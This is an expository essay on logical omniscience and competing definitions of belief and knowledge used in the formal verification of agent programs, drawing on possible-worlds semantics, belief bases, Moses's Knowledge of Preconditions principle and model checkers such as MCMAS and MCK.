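# Logical omniscience and the representation of belief in agent verification

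## What does it mean to say that a program believes something?

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to establish that a program behaves as its designers require. An agent program, such as the control software of a warehouse robot, chooses its own actions over time in pursuit of goals. Requirements on agent programs often mention beliefs. A designer may want a guarantee that a cleaning robot never sets out to clean a room it already believes is clean, or that it heads for the charger whenever it believes its battery is low. To check such a requirement, we must first settle what makes it true that the program believes something at a given moment.

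Logicians and computer scientists have two main answers. The first treats belief as closed under logical consequence, so the program believes all logical truths and everything that follows logically from its beliefs. This idealisation is usually called logical omniscience. The second counts only what the program's state contains, or what its own inference steps have produced so far. Real programs have limited time and memory, so a program in a given state can believe a formula under the first answer but not under the second.

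### Why verifiers use a belief operator

Many agent programs follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A BDI agent stores beliefs about its surroundings, goals (its "desires"), and the plans it is currently carrying out (its "intentions"). Alechina, Dastani and colleagues (2010), in *Reasoning about agent deliberation*, give a small example in SimpleAPL, a simplified agent language. The agent starts with the beliefs *home* and *raining* and the goals *breakfast* and *work*. Its rule for getting from home to work is to take an umbrella if it believes it is raining, or sunglasses otherwise, and then walk. It can walk to work only while it believes it is at home. Walking deletes the belief *home* and adds the belief *work*. The goal *work* then disappears because the agent believes it has achieved it.

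This is still a program, and one could describe it as verifiers describe any other program, with one variable for each fact about its state. Alechina and Logan, in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, explain what goes missing if one does. Let the variable u₁ stand for the fact that the agent believes p, and u₂ for the fact that it has p as a goal. Nothing in the notation now shows that u₁ and u₂ concern the same p. A verifier who wants to state that the agent never pursues what it believes achieved has to write "not both u₁ and u₂", then "not both u₃ and u₄" for the next proposition, and so on down the list, and a reader of that list could not tell what general rule it enforces. With an operator B for "the agent believes that" and G for "the agent has the goal that", the rule takes one line, for every p:

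Bp → ¬Gp

A verifier who has written down a requirement like this can test it by model checking. The verifier supplies a formula φ and a model M of all the states the system can be in and all the moves between them, and a program automatically works out whether φ holds in M. In theorem proving, the verifier instead describes the agent program by a set of axioms and derives φ from them. Alechina and Logan used theorem provers to show that a vacuum-cleaning agent, starting in the first of two rooms with a charged battery, will believe both rooms are clean after three rounds of its program.

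Verifiers also distinguish safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Bp → ¬Gp is a safety property because a single state in which the agent pursues a goal it believes it has achieved would violate it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that the agent both eats breakfast and arrives at work. The breakfast program satisfies the safety property in every state, but it can fail the liveness property if the agent walks out of the door before eating. Eating also requires the belief *home*, and no action in the program restores that belief after the agent leaves, so the agent never eats.

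All of this assumes that Bp is true in some states and false in others. It was clear which states made u₁ true, because u₁ was a name for a fact about the state. But B applies to every formula, so it needs a general rule for determining the states in which the resulting formula is true.

### Belief as truth in every possible world

The older rule comes from philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), G. H. von Wright started the modern formal study of knowledge and belief in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) supplied the interpretation the field has relied on since. In that interpretation, having information means being able to rule out possibilities.

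The encyclopedia's example is Zoe, who cannot see her yard and wonders whether there is a hen in it and whether there is a dog. That makes four possible situations, or "worlds": hen and dog, hen only, dog only, and neither. The hen clucks all the time and Zoe's hearing is good, so when she hears clucking she can discard the two worlds without a hen. The dog never barks, so she cannot discard any worlds by listening for it. Both remaining worlds contain a hen, so Zoe knows that there is a hen. She does not know whether there is a dog, because only one of them contains a dog.

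Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, give a compact formal version for a single agent. A model M has a set W of worlds, a subset W′ containing the worlds that the agent considers possible, and an assignment of true or false to each atomic sentence at each world. Negation and conjunction work at each world as they do in ordinary truth tables. With B in place of their K (for "knows"), the remaining clause is:

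Bφ is true at a world w if and only if φ is true at every world w′ in W′.

Knowledge requires W′, the set of worlds the agent considers possible, to include the actual world, so whatever the agent knows is true. Belief does not require this, so an agent can believe falsehoods. If the worlds an agent considers possible vary from state to state, a relation between worlds replaces the fixed set W′. In interpreted systems, a version of this model from computer science, this relation is determined by each agent's local state, the part of the system's state available to it.

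### Three consequences of the definition

Logical omniscience follows from that clause in a few lines.

First, the agent believes every tautology. A tautology such as p ∨ ¬p is true under every assignment of truth values, so it is true at every world in W, and hence at every world in W′, whatever W′ contains. The agent therefore believes it, by the clause for B. From the start, the agent's beliefs include even tautologies so long that a program would take a century to check them.

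Closure under implication is the principle that Bp and B(p → q) together imply Bq. If Bp and B(p → q) are true, then p and p → q are both true at every world in W′. By the truth table for →, q is also true at every world in W′, which is what Bq means.

The third consequence is closure under logical equivalence. Two formulas are logically equivalent when they are true at exactly the same worlds, for example p → q and ¬q → ¬p. If one holds throughout W′, so does the other, so an agent that believes one also believes the other.

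*Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago, 2006) treats logical omniscience as a family of closure conditions and lists seven, though people often use the term as if it named a single property. The conditions are worth distinguishing because an agent can satisfy some and not others. An agent with no beliefs trivially satisfies closure under implication, yet believes no tautologies. An agent whose beliefs are closed only under equivalence may believe "it is cold and wet" without believing "it is cold".

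A less obvious case is an agent that draws every consequence of each belief taken singly but never combines two beliefs. If it believes p and p → q, it will also believe all the tautologies and everything that follows from either belief alone, but not q, which follows only from the two together. Its beliefs are therefore not closed under implication, which requires combining premises.

Belief in all tautologies and closure under implication together yield the full idealisation. Suppose the agent believes p₁ and p₂, and q follows from them. Then p₁ → (p₂ → q) is a tautology, so the agent believes it, and applying closure under implication twice gives belief in q. The same argument works for any finite number of premises. A verifier who adopts the possible-worlds clause must accept the stronger conditions along with the weaker ones.

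### Hintikka's problem

Hintikka described the problem of logical omniscience in his 1962 book, before it had that name. He pointed out that it is wrong to infer that someone knows q merely because he knows p and q follows from p, since the person "may fail to see that p entails q". Mathematics has many such cases. *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Hawke, Özgün and Berto, 2019) mentions Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Someone can know the standard axioms of arithmetic, which may well settle the conjecture, without knowing whether it is true.

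Hintikka kept the rules but reinterpreted them. Suppose a man knows the premises but denies knowing q. If someone could lead him from those premises to q by an argument he would accept, it would be irrational for him to keep denying that he knows q, and in that sense his position is indefensible. On this reading, the logic describes which combinations of claims a person could defend, so omniscience is harmless.

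Jago thinks the reply fails, and the argument looks right. If "indefensible" depends on what the person would actually accept, then it doesn't match Hintikka's logic, because some of the sentences involved are too long for any physical being to parse, let alone accept. If it means only that a proof of q from the premises exists, then it matches the logic perfectly but adds nothing to the fact that q follows from the premises, which was never in doubt. A more modest reading survives, on which the operator picks out what is implicit in a person's information, whether or not the person has worked it out. That notion is legitimate, but it is different from what the person, or the program, has available to act on.

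The computer scientist Kurt Konolige showed that treating the two as the same leads to odd results. *Belief and Incompleteness* begins with two advanced chess programs about to play a game. The first asks whether the second knows the rules, and the second confirms that it does. The first concludes that the second must then know whether White can force a win from the opening position. The second thinks this over and agrees, so they decide there is no reason to play.

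Each step is correct if belief is closed under logical consequence. Chess is a finite game, so the rules settle whether White has a forced win. Let W be the statement that White has a forced win. Either W or ¬W follows from the rules, so an omniscient agent that believes the rules also believes W or believes ¬W, that is, BW ∨ B¬W. This is much stronger than believing the tautology, B(W ∨ ¬W), which an agent can do without believing either W or ¬W. In fact neither program could search the whole tree of possible games, and Konolige adds that the fastest foreseeable computers couldn't either. The error is in the model of belief that each program applies to the other and then to itself. Someone who verifies a program with a model in which belief is closed under consequence makes the same assumption about it that the first chess program made about the second.

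Treating an agent's beliefs as closed under consequence also removes time from the model. As Alechina and Logan point out, such an agent has nothing left to deliberate about, so its deliberation takes no time, but the time many agents need to reach an answer is exactly what the verifier is worried about.

### Belief as what the program stores

The alternative begins from the belief base, the finite set of formulas that a program stores as its beliefs. In its simplest form the rule is that Bφ is true in a state if and only if φ is a member of the belief base in that state. Take a delivery robot that stores three formulas:

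- p: the lift is out of order
- p → q: if the lift is out of order, the parcel cannot arrive today
- q → r: if the parcel cannot arrive today, the customer needs a message

In the possible-worlds model, suppose the robot considers possible exactly the worlds that fit these three formulas. Of the eight ways to assign true and false to p, q and r, only the one where p, q and r are all true satisfies all three formulas. So the robot believes q and r, as well as p ∧ r, ¬¬q, ¬q → ¬p and infinitely many other formulas.

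On the belief-base reading, the robot has three beliefs. They do not include r, ¬q → ¬p (which is equivalent to a formula the robot stores), or p ∨ ¬p, so all three closure properties fail in this state. If the program messages the customer only when it finds r in its belief base, it will not send the message.

In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) looked for a notion of belief better suited to computer systems that store knowledge than the one in Hintikka's tradition, and the two terms in the title are still used. An explicit belief is a formula that the agent's state contains, or that an observer can read directly off it. An implicit belief is one that follows from the agent's explicit beliefs or information, whether or not the agent has derived it. The robot explicitly believes p and implicitly believes r, without contradiction. Problems arise when a specification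 uses B without saying which kind of belief it means, and its author meant one kind while the verification tool computes the other.

Many programs reason, so a program may believe more than it stores. *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (Konolige, 1984) represents an agent as having an initial set of beliefs and a process that derives some of their consequences, though not necessarily all. Suppose a robot stores p, p → q and q → r, and can apply modus ponens, the rule that derives q from p and p → q. After one application it has q, and after two it has r. Whether it believes r then depends on which inference rules it has and, if the verifier counts steps, on how many it has carried out.

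### The agent's logic and the verifier's logic

A verifier can use logic to reason about a program's beliefs without assuming that the program has the same logical abilities. Alechina and Logan separate the agent's logic, meaning the beliefs and reasoning abilities ascribed to the agent, from the logic used to reason about the agent. Bp ∨ ¬Bp is a truth of the verifier's logic, because the agent either believes p or does not, but B(p ∨ ¬p) ascribes a particular belief to the agent and may be false. Similarly, a verifier who has established Bp and Bp → Bq can conclude Bq, because the inference is the verifier's own. The verifier can get Bq from Bp and B(p → q) only if the agent has made the inference.

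Halpern and Pucella prove that if models simply list the formulas the agent knows at each world, then the formulas valid in all such models are the valid formulas of ordinary propositional logic, with each Kφ treated as an atom with no internal structure. The verifier can therefore reason classically about an agent without assuming that the agent reasons at all.

Some philosophers think this is too little. Hawke and colleagues object that if any list of sentences can be a body of knowledge, an agent could know that Jones is horrendously late without knowing that Jones is late, which they think is impossible. Their objection is plausible as a claim about what the word "know" means, but Alechina and Logan have a different aim. They deliberately leave the belief operator without logical laws, so that its properties can come from the architecture and program of the agent in question. If an agent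 runs a full classical reasoner, perhaps over a restricted language, they are content to model its beliefs as closed under classical inference. They do not model beliefs this way for an agent that only matches queries against a database of stored literals (atomic sentences and their negations).

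## What does a closed model of knowledge prove about a program?

People who design distributed systems, in which programs on separate machines work together by exchanging messages, routinely say that a program knows things it has probably never inferred. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) gives a typical remark: once a process receives an acknowledgement, it knows that the other process is ready. The designer means that the process could not be in its present state unless the other process were ready. Knowledge in this sense is closed under logical consequence, so an agent that only matches queries against stored literals is credited with the consequences of what it stores. This seems odd, because such an agent draws no inferences. The best argument for closure is a theorem, proved by Moses, that links what a program knows to what it can safely do.

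### Runs, local states and indistinguishability

The definition starts from all the ways the system could behave. A global state is a snapshot of the whole system at one instant. It consists of a local state for each agent and a state of the environment, which covers everything else, such as messages in transit. An agent's local state should contain whatever the agent can use to choose an action. Depending on the program, that may be the full contents of its memory or the list of events it has observed.

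A run r assigns a global state to each time 0, 1, 2 and so on, so it is one complete history. A system R is a set of runs. A point (r, t) is time t in run r, and rᵢ(t) is agent i's local state at that point. Two points are indistinguishable to agent i if its local state is the same at both:

(r, t) ≈ᵢ (r′, t′) if and only if rᵢ(t) = r′ᵢ(t′)

An interpreted system consists of R together with a specification of which atomic sentences are true at which points. The clause for knowledge is then:

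Kᵢφ is true at (r, t) if and only if φ is true at every point of R that agent i cannot distinguish from (r, t).

This is the same possible-worlds clause, with points as the worlds, so knowledge has all three closure properties for the reasons already given. Here, the program and its surroundings determine the runs in R, and the agent's local states determine which points it cannot tell apart, so the verifier does not have to guess which worlds the agent considers possible. Every point is indistinguishable from itself, so whatever an agent knows is true.

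An agent's knowledge at a point depends on the whole set of runs R, including runs that never happen. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message at time 1 and it reaches him at time 2. If every message in R arrives after exactly one step, Alice knows at time 2 that Bob has her message. If R also contains runs in which messages get lost, she does not know this, even though the actual run is the same.

### Knowledge without inference

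The clause for Kᵢ does not mention inference. Moses illustrates this with a bedside lamp. When the switch is off, it "knows" that the lamp is dark, because the lamp is dark at every point where the switch is in that position. When the switch is on, it knows that the lamp is lit only if R contains no run with a burnt-out bulb or a faulty cord. The switch infers none of this. Moses calls the definition external because an observer ascribes the knowledge and the agent need not be able to compute it.

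A defender of closure can therefore answer Konolige's example of the two chess programs. On the external definition, a program knows something when its local state carries the information. The second program knows whether White can force a win, since the answer is the same at every point of every run. But it doesn't follow that the program could find the answer, so the game is still worth playing. The theorem holds even though critics charge that such knowledge is not grounded in the program's own data, and the definition can raise false alarms when the agent is an adversary trying to break a code.

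### Two programs that lack information

Moses's main example is a task he calls Computing the Max. Four agents stand in a row, and each starts with a number. Agent 1 must print the largest of the four numbers and nothing else. Its own number is 75. Agent 2, its only neighbour, has 100, which happens to be the maximum, and sends it the message "my value is 100".

If Agent 1 now prints 100, it will be right. But in another run, identical except that Agent 3 has 150, Agent 1 can receive the same message from Agent 2 and end up in the same local state. Agent 1 therefore does not know that the maximum is 100, and a program that prints 100 in the first run will also print it in the second, where 100 is wrong.

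What Agent 1 must hear to know the answer depends on the rules the other agents follow. Suppose that, starting from Agent 4, each agent passes on the larger of its own number and the number it has just received. If Agent 2 sends 100, Agent 1 knows that 100 is the largest of the other three numbers, and it can safely print 100 after seeing only one number besides its own. But even all four numbers are not enough if R includes runs with a fifth agent.

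Agent 1 can also learn the answer by waiting. Suppose all the agents start at time 0, messages take one time step, agents forward only numbers larger than any they have already sent, and no agent is more than three steps from agent 1. Agent 1 receives 100 at time 1 and nothing after that. From then on, only the clock in its local state changes, but at time 3 it knows that the maximum is 100, because a larger number would have arrived by then.

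In another of Moses's examples, a bank requires its cash machines to pay only customers with enough credit. Alice has plenty, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and turns her away. The bank's rule concerns her account and does not mention what the machine knows. Still, if the machine paid Alice in this state, it would also pay a customer without enough credit in some run that it cannot distinguish from this one. To obey the rule, the machine therefore needs information about a customer's account before it pays.

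### The Knowledge of Preconditions principle

Moses turns this reasoning into a general theorem, which needs two definitions. A fact φ is a necessary condition for agent i to perform an action α in R if φ is true at every point of R where i performs α. An action α is a conscious action for i if i's local state completely determines whether i performs it. The word has nothing to do with awareness. It means that if i performs α at one point, it also performs α at every point where its local state is the same. The Knowledge of Preconditions principle is then:

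If α is a conscious action for i, and φ is a necessary condition for i to perform α, then Kᵢφ is also a necessary condition for i to perform α.

The proof takes four steps.

1. Take any point (r, t) at which i performs α, and any point (r′, t′) that i cannot distinguish from it.
2. Agent i has the same local state at both points and α is a conscious action, so i performs α at (r′, t′) as well.
3. Since φ is a necessary condition for α, φ is true at (r′, t′).
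4. The choice of (r′, t′) was arbitrary, so φ is true at every point that i cannot distinguish from (r, t). That is what it means for Kᵢφ to be true at (r, t).

The argument does not depend on network layout, message speed or the kind of task, but it does require the action to be conscious. A deterministic program that gets a turn at every time step meets this condition. A program that tosses coins can also meet it if its local state records the results. The condition fails in asynchronous systems, where the agent's local state does not determine when it gets to move, so the agent may act at one point and wait at another with the same local state. Moses notes that the theorem in this form does not cover such systems, though variants of it do.

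For a single agent, the principle can't catch errors that an ordinary specification would miss. If paying is a conscious action, the requirement "whenever the machine pays, the customer has credit" holds in exactly the same systems as "whenever the machine pays, it knows that the customer has credit". The first implies the second by the principle, and the second implies the first because whatever an agent knows is true. A verifier who only wants to check whether the machine ever pays when the customer has no credit can therefore leave K out.

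The knowledge operator is more useful to a designer. It identifies the states in which the machine lacks the information to pay safely, so the designer can see which messages are missing. It doesn't guarantee that the machine will pay when it can. Moses says that a designer must both get the information to the agent and make sure that the agent detects that it has it. If a machine's memory implies that Alice has credit, but the machine has no routine for working that out, it knows that she has credit and may still never pay her. Checking that the machine knows about her credit will not reveal this liveness failure.

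### Why the principle requires closure

Suppose φ is a necessary condition for α and φ entails ψ. Whenever the agent performs α, φ is true, so ψ is true as well. Hence ψ is also a necessary condition for α, and by the principle the agent must know ψ when it acts. For example, a machine that pays only when the balance is at least 100 also pays only when the account is not overdrawn.

Suppose a verifier uses another operator, B, but keeps the principle, so that Bφ is true whenever the agent performs a conscious action for which φ is necessary. When the agent acts, B must apply to every consequence of φ. It must also apply to every tautology, because a tautology is true at every point and so is necessary for anything. If φ and χ are both necessary for α, so is their conjunction, and B must apply to that too. The formulas that the principle forces on the agent are therefore closed under logical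 consequence.

This does not make B closed, since B might apply to other formulas too, and the principle does not cover an agent that is doing nothing. But suppose a program writes its entire local state to a log at every step. It writes a given entry in only one local state, so the necessary conditions for writing that entry are exactly the facts that are true at every point with that local state. Those are the facts the program knows, so B must apply to everything that K applies to. B applies to nothing more if it depends only on the local state and never ascribes a false belief. In that case, if Bφ is true at one point, it is true at every point with the same local state, so φ is true at all of them and the program knows φ. For this program, K is therefore the only operator that meets all the requirements.

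The view that an agent believes only the formulas it stores fails the test. Suppose the cash machine stores the formula *balance(alice) = 500*, compares 500 with the 100 that Alice asks for, and pays her. Its belief base does not contain *balance(alice) ≥ 100*, so on this view a correct machine has paid Alice without believing that she has enough credit. The designer could add the missing formula, but the principle requires infinitely many formulas and a belief base is finite.

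*Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (Nataf, Goren and Moses, 2022) gives a more extreme case, using the principle to study what processes can learn from silence. A source holds a value, 0 or 1. A distant process j must set a variable to 1 if the value is 1 and nothing fails, and must never do so if the value is 0. Three relays lie between them, and at most two processes can crash. If the value is 1, the source reports it to two relays and sends nothing to the third, and then no relay sends anything to j. If the value is 0, the source reports it to all three relays, and they pass it on to j.

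Suppose j has heard nothing by time 2. If the value were 0, this silence would require at least three crashes, but at most two can occur. So j knows that the value is 1, which the principle says it must know before it can safely set its variable. The program for j only has to check that no message has arrived. It acts correctly without storing a formula about the source. Informing j through silence also saves money where the lines to j are expensive. In the network that Nataf and colleagues describe, it costs 2 units, compared with 1,001 for an ordinary chain of messages.

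A defender of belief bases can reply that nobody needs the principle to hold for stored formulas. To find out why a program acted, a verifier should look in the belief base for the formula that the program's rule tested. That seems correct. But a list of stored formulas can fail to show whether the program had enough information to act safely, as in the case of j.

Even some logicians who define belief from local states now give up part of closure. In *Unbelievably Complex*, van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues (2026) define a kind of belief that can be false, which they expect to help in describing faulty agents. They evaluate formulas in partial states, which may include only some of the agents, and a formula about an absent agent is undefined. Let p be about Bob and q about Carol. Then p → q has a truth value only in partial states that include both, whereas q has one wherever Carol is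 present. Under their definition, Alice can therefore believe p and p → q without believing q, because q may be false in a partial state that includes Carol but not Bob.

### Acting at the same moment

Coordination between several agents requires much more knowledge. In the firing squad problem, any member of a group may receive a "go" message from outside. The agents must then all *fire* at the same instant, and none may fire unless a go message has arrived. Firing could represent, for example, making the same change to every copy of a database.

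Let ψ be the fact that a go message has arrived. Since ψ is a necessary condition for firing, the principle implies that each agent knows ψ when it fires. But agent i fires only when agent j does, so "j knows ψ" is true whenever i fires. That makes Kⱼψ a necessary condition for i's action, so by the principle i must know it, and KᵢKⱼψ holds. The same argument applies to KᵢKⱼψ and to each longer formula it produces. When the agents fire, then, everyone knows ψ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, which means that ψ is common knowledge. Moses proves by induction on the length of the chain of K operators that, if actions are conscious and necessarily simultaneous, any necessary condition for one of them must be common knowledge in the group when they occur.

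Actions that must occur in a fixed order require less knowledge. If Agent 2 may act only after Agent 1 has, and Agent 1 may act only after ψ becomes true, then Agent 2 must know that Agent 1 knows ψ before acting. Moses proves this for chains of any length, assuming that ψ stays true once it is true and that agents remember having acted.

No program could store the infinitely many formulas that common knowledge involves, but the external definition doesn't require it to. The definition also helps to explain why some tasks are impossible. In the coordinated attack problem, processes must agree on a joint action within a fixed number of rounds, although any or all of their messages may get lost. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee this. A randomised algorithm by Varghese and Lynch succeeds if the designer accepts a 1/R risk of disagreement for R rounds. They also proved that no algorithm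 could get the risk below 1/(R+1). *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) closed the gap by raising this lower bound to 1/R. It also showed that the "information level" that each process computes in the algorithm corresponds to a finite number of repetitions of "everyone knows". The processes can't attain common knowledge here, but with more rounds they can reach more of these repetitions and reduce the risk.

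### How a model checker evaluates knowledge

MCMAS is a model checker for multi-agent systems. The user describes each agent by its local variables, its possible actions, the actions it may take in each local state, and how its local state changes. The tool computes the reachable global states. To find where Kᵢφ is true, it collects the reachable states in which φ is false, then adds every reachable state in which agent i has the same local state as in one of them. Kᵢφ is true in the remaining reachable states. The tool does not simulate any reasoning by agent i.

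A standard example has a Sender that transmits one bit to a Receiver over a channel that can lose messages in either direction. The Sender repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgement, and the Receiver keeps sending acknowledgements once it has the bit. Ignoring the channel's state, the system can reach six states. Kₛ denotes what the Sender knows, and Kᵣ denotes what the Receiver knows.

| Sender's bit | Sender has an acknowledgement | Receiver has | Kᵣ(bit is 0) | KₛKᵣ(bit is 0) |
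|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | nothing | false | false |
| 0 | no | 0 | true | false |
| 0 | yes | 0 | true | true |
| 1 | no | nothing | false | false |
| 1 | no | 1 | false | false |
| 1 | yes | 1 | false | false |

To evaluate Kᵣ(bit is 0), the tool starts with the three states in which the bit is 1 and adds the first row, because the Receiver has nothing there, just as in the fourth. The formula therefore holds in the second and third rows. To evaluate KₛKᵣ(bit is 0), the tool starts with the four states in which the Receiver does not know that the bit is 0 and adds the second row, because the Sender's local state there is the same as in the first. This formula holds only in the third row, so once an acknowledgement arrives, the Sender knows that the Receiver knows the bit.

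The Receiver's local state is the same in the second and third rows, so the Receiver can't tell whether its acknowledgement got through. KᵣKₛKᵣ(bit is 0) is therefore false in every state. Common knowledge of the bit requires this third level, so there is none even after a successful exchange.

Real models have too many states to list, so MCMAS stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are compressed representations of true-or-false functions. To find the states that look the same to agent i, it drops the other agents' variables and intersects the result with the reachable states. An agent in MCMAS has no memory beyond the current values of its variables. If a designer leaves out a variable that the real program has, MCMAS may report that the program lacks knowledge it actually has.

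Imperial College London distributes MCMAS as open-source software for Linux, Mac and Windows. The latest public release is version 1.3.0, and its graphical interface requires Java 7, which dates from 2011.

### Degrees of belief in a cockpit

A safety engineer may want to know how far an operator's information falls short of knowledge. Chen, Primiero and colleagues, in *A Computationally Grounded, Weighted Doxastic Logic*, introduce a logic called COGWED that adds degrees of belief to interpreted systems. In its simpler version, the degree to which agent i believes φ in a state g is a ratio:

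(number of states that i cannot distinguish from g in which φ is true) ÷ (number of states that i cannot distinguish from g)

A degree of 1 is the same as Kᵢφ. Suppose instead that an agent counts as believing whatever has a degree of at least 0.95. It still believes everything that follows from any single belief, because if φ entails ψ, then ψ is true in at least as many of the states as φ. But it may believe two propositions without believing their conjunction. Out of 100 indistinguishable states, p might be true in 95 and q in 95, but both in only 90. The agent then believes p and believes q but does not believe p ∧ q. It resembles the agent described earlier that draws every consequence of each belief separately and never combines two.

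Chen and colleagues applied the logic to a model of Air France flight 447, which crashed while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The speed sensors had failed, and the pilots did not recognise the stall. They adapted a simulation from NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilot's local state contains the observed temperature, speed, vertical speed, altitude and attitude (whether the nose points up, level or down), and the pilot can also see whether the autopilot is on. Sensors can break, so an observed value may differ from the real one. The stall warning never fails in the model, but it switches off at very low speeds, as it did on the real plane.

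The simulation began in level flight at 38,000 feet with everything working, and the researchers then introduced sensor failures. They divided continuous quantities such as speed into a few bands, which gave about 200 million possible states, about 160,000 of them reachable. They checked whether the plane could reach a state in which it was stalling while the pilot's degree of belief in a stall was below 5%. The check took less than eight seconds and found 25 such states, five of them with a degree of belief below 1.5%. In those five, ice had blocked the speed sensors, the nose was up, and the plane was flying so slowly that the stall warning had gone silent. Lowering the nose, the right response, would raise the speed and set the warning off again.

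Chen and colleagues say that their model is not meant to represent the accident accurately. The simulation had no failure rates, so the logic counts every state equally, and dividing speed into different bands could change the percentages. A figure of 1.5% is therefore not the probability that a pilot would recognise the stall. The model does show that one combination of readings is compatible with both a stall and a great many states in which the plane is flying normally. No pilot could tell these states apart from the readings alone, so Chen and colleagues suggest an extra visual indicator that would distinguish some of them. The external definition suits this purpose because the engineer wants to know what information the cockpit gives the pilot.

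### Finding the earliest moment to act

*Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, 2025) uses common knowledge to improve published protocols. It applies MCK, another model checker for knowledge, to simultaneous Byzantine agreement, in which each of n agents starts with a preferred value. Up to t agents may crash, and the rest must all settle on the same value in the same round.

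An agent may be unable to tell whether it is faulty, so the researchers replaced knowledge with a slightly weaker notion, belief. Agent i believes φ if it knows that if i is not faulty, then φ is true. An agent should decide on a value as soon as it believes that the non-faulty agents have common belief that someone started with that value. The outer "it believes" is needed because, as *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (2025) points out, the conditions in such a program must be local to the agent that tests them.

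One of the protocols was FloodSet, a textbook method. In every round, each agent broadcasts all the values it has seen so far, and after t + 1 rounds it picks the lowest. With at most t crashes, at least one of those rounds must pass without a crash, and from then on all the surviving agents have the same values. Model checking with MCK showed that this wait is longer than necessary for three agents and up to two crashes. The researchers worked out that when t is at least n − 1, where n is the number of agents, the agents can decide after n − 1 rounds, so these three agents need two rounds instead of three. Either one of those rounds passes without a crash, or n − 1 agents have crashed and only one is left. Alpturer and colleagues later proved the result for any number of agents and crashes.

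They also used MCK to construct the decision rule automatically. The tool replaces a program's test for common belief with an equivalent condition on the agent's own variables. For FloodSet, this is a condition on the number of rounds so far. This completes the second of the designer's jobs that Moses lists, because the agent can now detect that it has the knowledge it needs.

The method currently works only for small systems. Checking FloodSet with up to two crashes took about a quarter of a second for three agents and 35 seconds for five, and with six it did not finish within the ten-minute limit. Constructing decision rules was slower. With a more elaborate protocol by Dwork and Moses, the knowledge check ran out of time at three agents. MCK used a different technique to check that protocol's ordinary requirements, which contain no knowledge operators, and took 2 minutes and 5 seconds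 for five agents and up to four crashes. This faster check is enough to establish that the agents always agree, while the knowledge check is for finding out whether they could have agreed sooner.

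## What connects an ascribed belief to the program's state?

When a verifier proves that a program believes something, the proof is about a mathematical model. It applies to the program only if the beliefs in the model correspond to something in the program. *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency* (Wooldridge, 2000) made this a general requirement. A theory of agents is computationally grounded if one can interpret it in terms of a concrete computational model. Wooldridge argues that without such an interpretation, nobody can claim that the theory expresses properties of real systems.

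*Reasoning about Visibility, Perception, and Knowledge* (1999) pointed out that few logics of agents met this requirement. The problem was the accessibility relation, which determines the worlds an agent considers possible in each state. Wiebe van der Hoek and Wooldridge complained in 2003 that there is usually "no precise relationship" between such relations and any concrete computational model. The breakfast agent described earlier, for example, stores the beliefs *home* and *raining*, but its code contains no list of worlds. One verifier could make every world accessible in which both beliefs are true, while another could include only those in which the streets are also wet. The agent believes that the streets are wet only in the second model, and the program doesn't determine which model is right.

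Alechina and Logan cite a model-checking project in which Wooldridge and his colleagues ran into this problem. The agents' architecture officially used accessibility relations, but the team modelled each agent's beliefs as a finite list of formulas.

### Deriving the relation from the program

Franco Raimondi and Alessio Lomuscio, who developed MCMAS, replied that the complaint does not apply to interpreted systems. Alechina and Logan paraphrase three reasons from Raimondi's doctoral thesis. A description of the system's runs already provides a model in which to evaluate formulas. Knowledge depends on whether two local states are equal, which is a concrete computational notion. And a local state can be an array of variables, so the verifier can describe an agent in as much detail as necessary.

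In *Automatic verification of multi-agent systems by model checking*, Raimondi and Lomuscio (2005) generate this model from each agent's rules, as already described for MCMAS. The worlds are the reachable global states, and two worlds are related for an agent when its local state is the same in both.

A small program from Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, in *MCMAS*, shows the result. Two trains share a tunnel. Each train has a single variable with three values: waiting, in the tunnel, or away. A green signal admits one waiting train and turns red, and it turns green again when that train leaves. A train that has left goes back to waiting at the next step. There are 18 combinations of values, but if both trains start out waiting at a green signal, the system can reach only five of them:

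| Signal | Train 1 | Train 2 |
|---|---|---|
| green | waiting | waiting |
| red | in the tunnel | waiting |
| red | waiting | in the tunnel |
| green | away | waiting |
| green | waiting | away |

Train 1 is in the tunnel in only one of these states, so it then knows that Train 2 is waiting. While Train 1 is waiting, it does not know whether Train 2 is in the tunnel, because it cannot tell three of the states apart. The verifier did not have to decide which worlds a train considers possible.

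Raimondi, in *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification*, suggests that temporal logic spread more widely than epistemic logic because its models have a clear link to programs. A path through the model is a possible execution. Interpreted systems link knowledge to programs in a similar way. Primiero, Raimondi and Rungta (2014), in *Model checking degrees of belief in a system of agents*, extended the approach to degrees of belief, which they derive from the system's possible executions, so nobody has to supply them from outside. These links meet Wooldridge's requirement as he stated it.

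### Is the detour through other states necessary?

Alechina and Logan reply that interpreted systems only look grounded. Suppose *paidᵢ* means that a variable in agent i's memory has the value *Paid*. Reading that variable should be enough to find out whether the agent knows *paidᵢ*. Under the definition of knowledge, however, we must find every global state in which the agent has the same local state and check *paidᵢ* in each. They call this a very roundabout way to define knowledge and object that it makes model checking more complex for no benefit.

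Examining the system's other reachable states is unnecessary for facts about the agent's own variables, because it always gives the same answer as reading the variable. But Train 1 has no variable that mentions Train 2. Its position carries information about Train 2 only because of how the whole system works, and one has to examine the other reachable states to find this out. On the external reading of knowledge, then, a claim that Train 1 knows something about Train 2 is partly a claim about those states.

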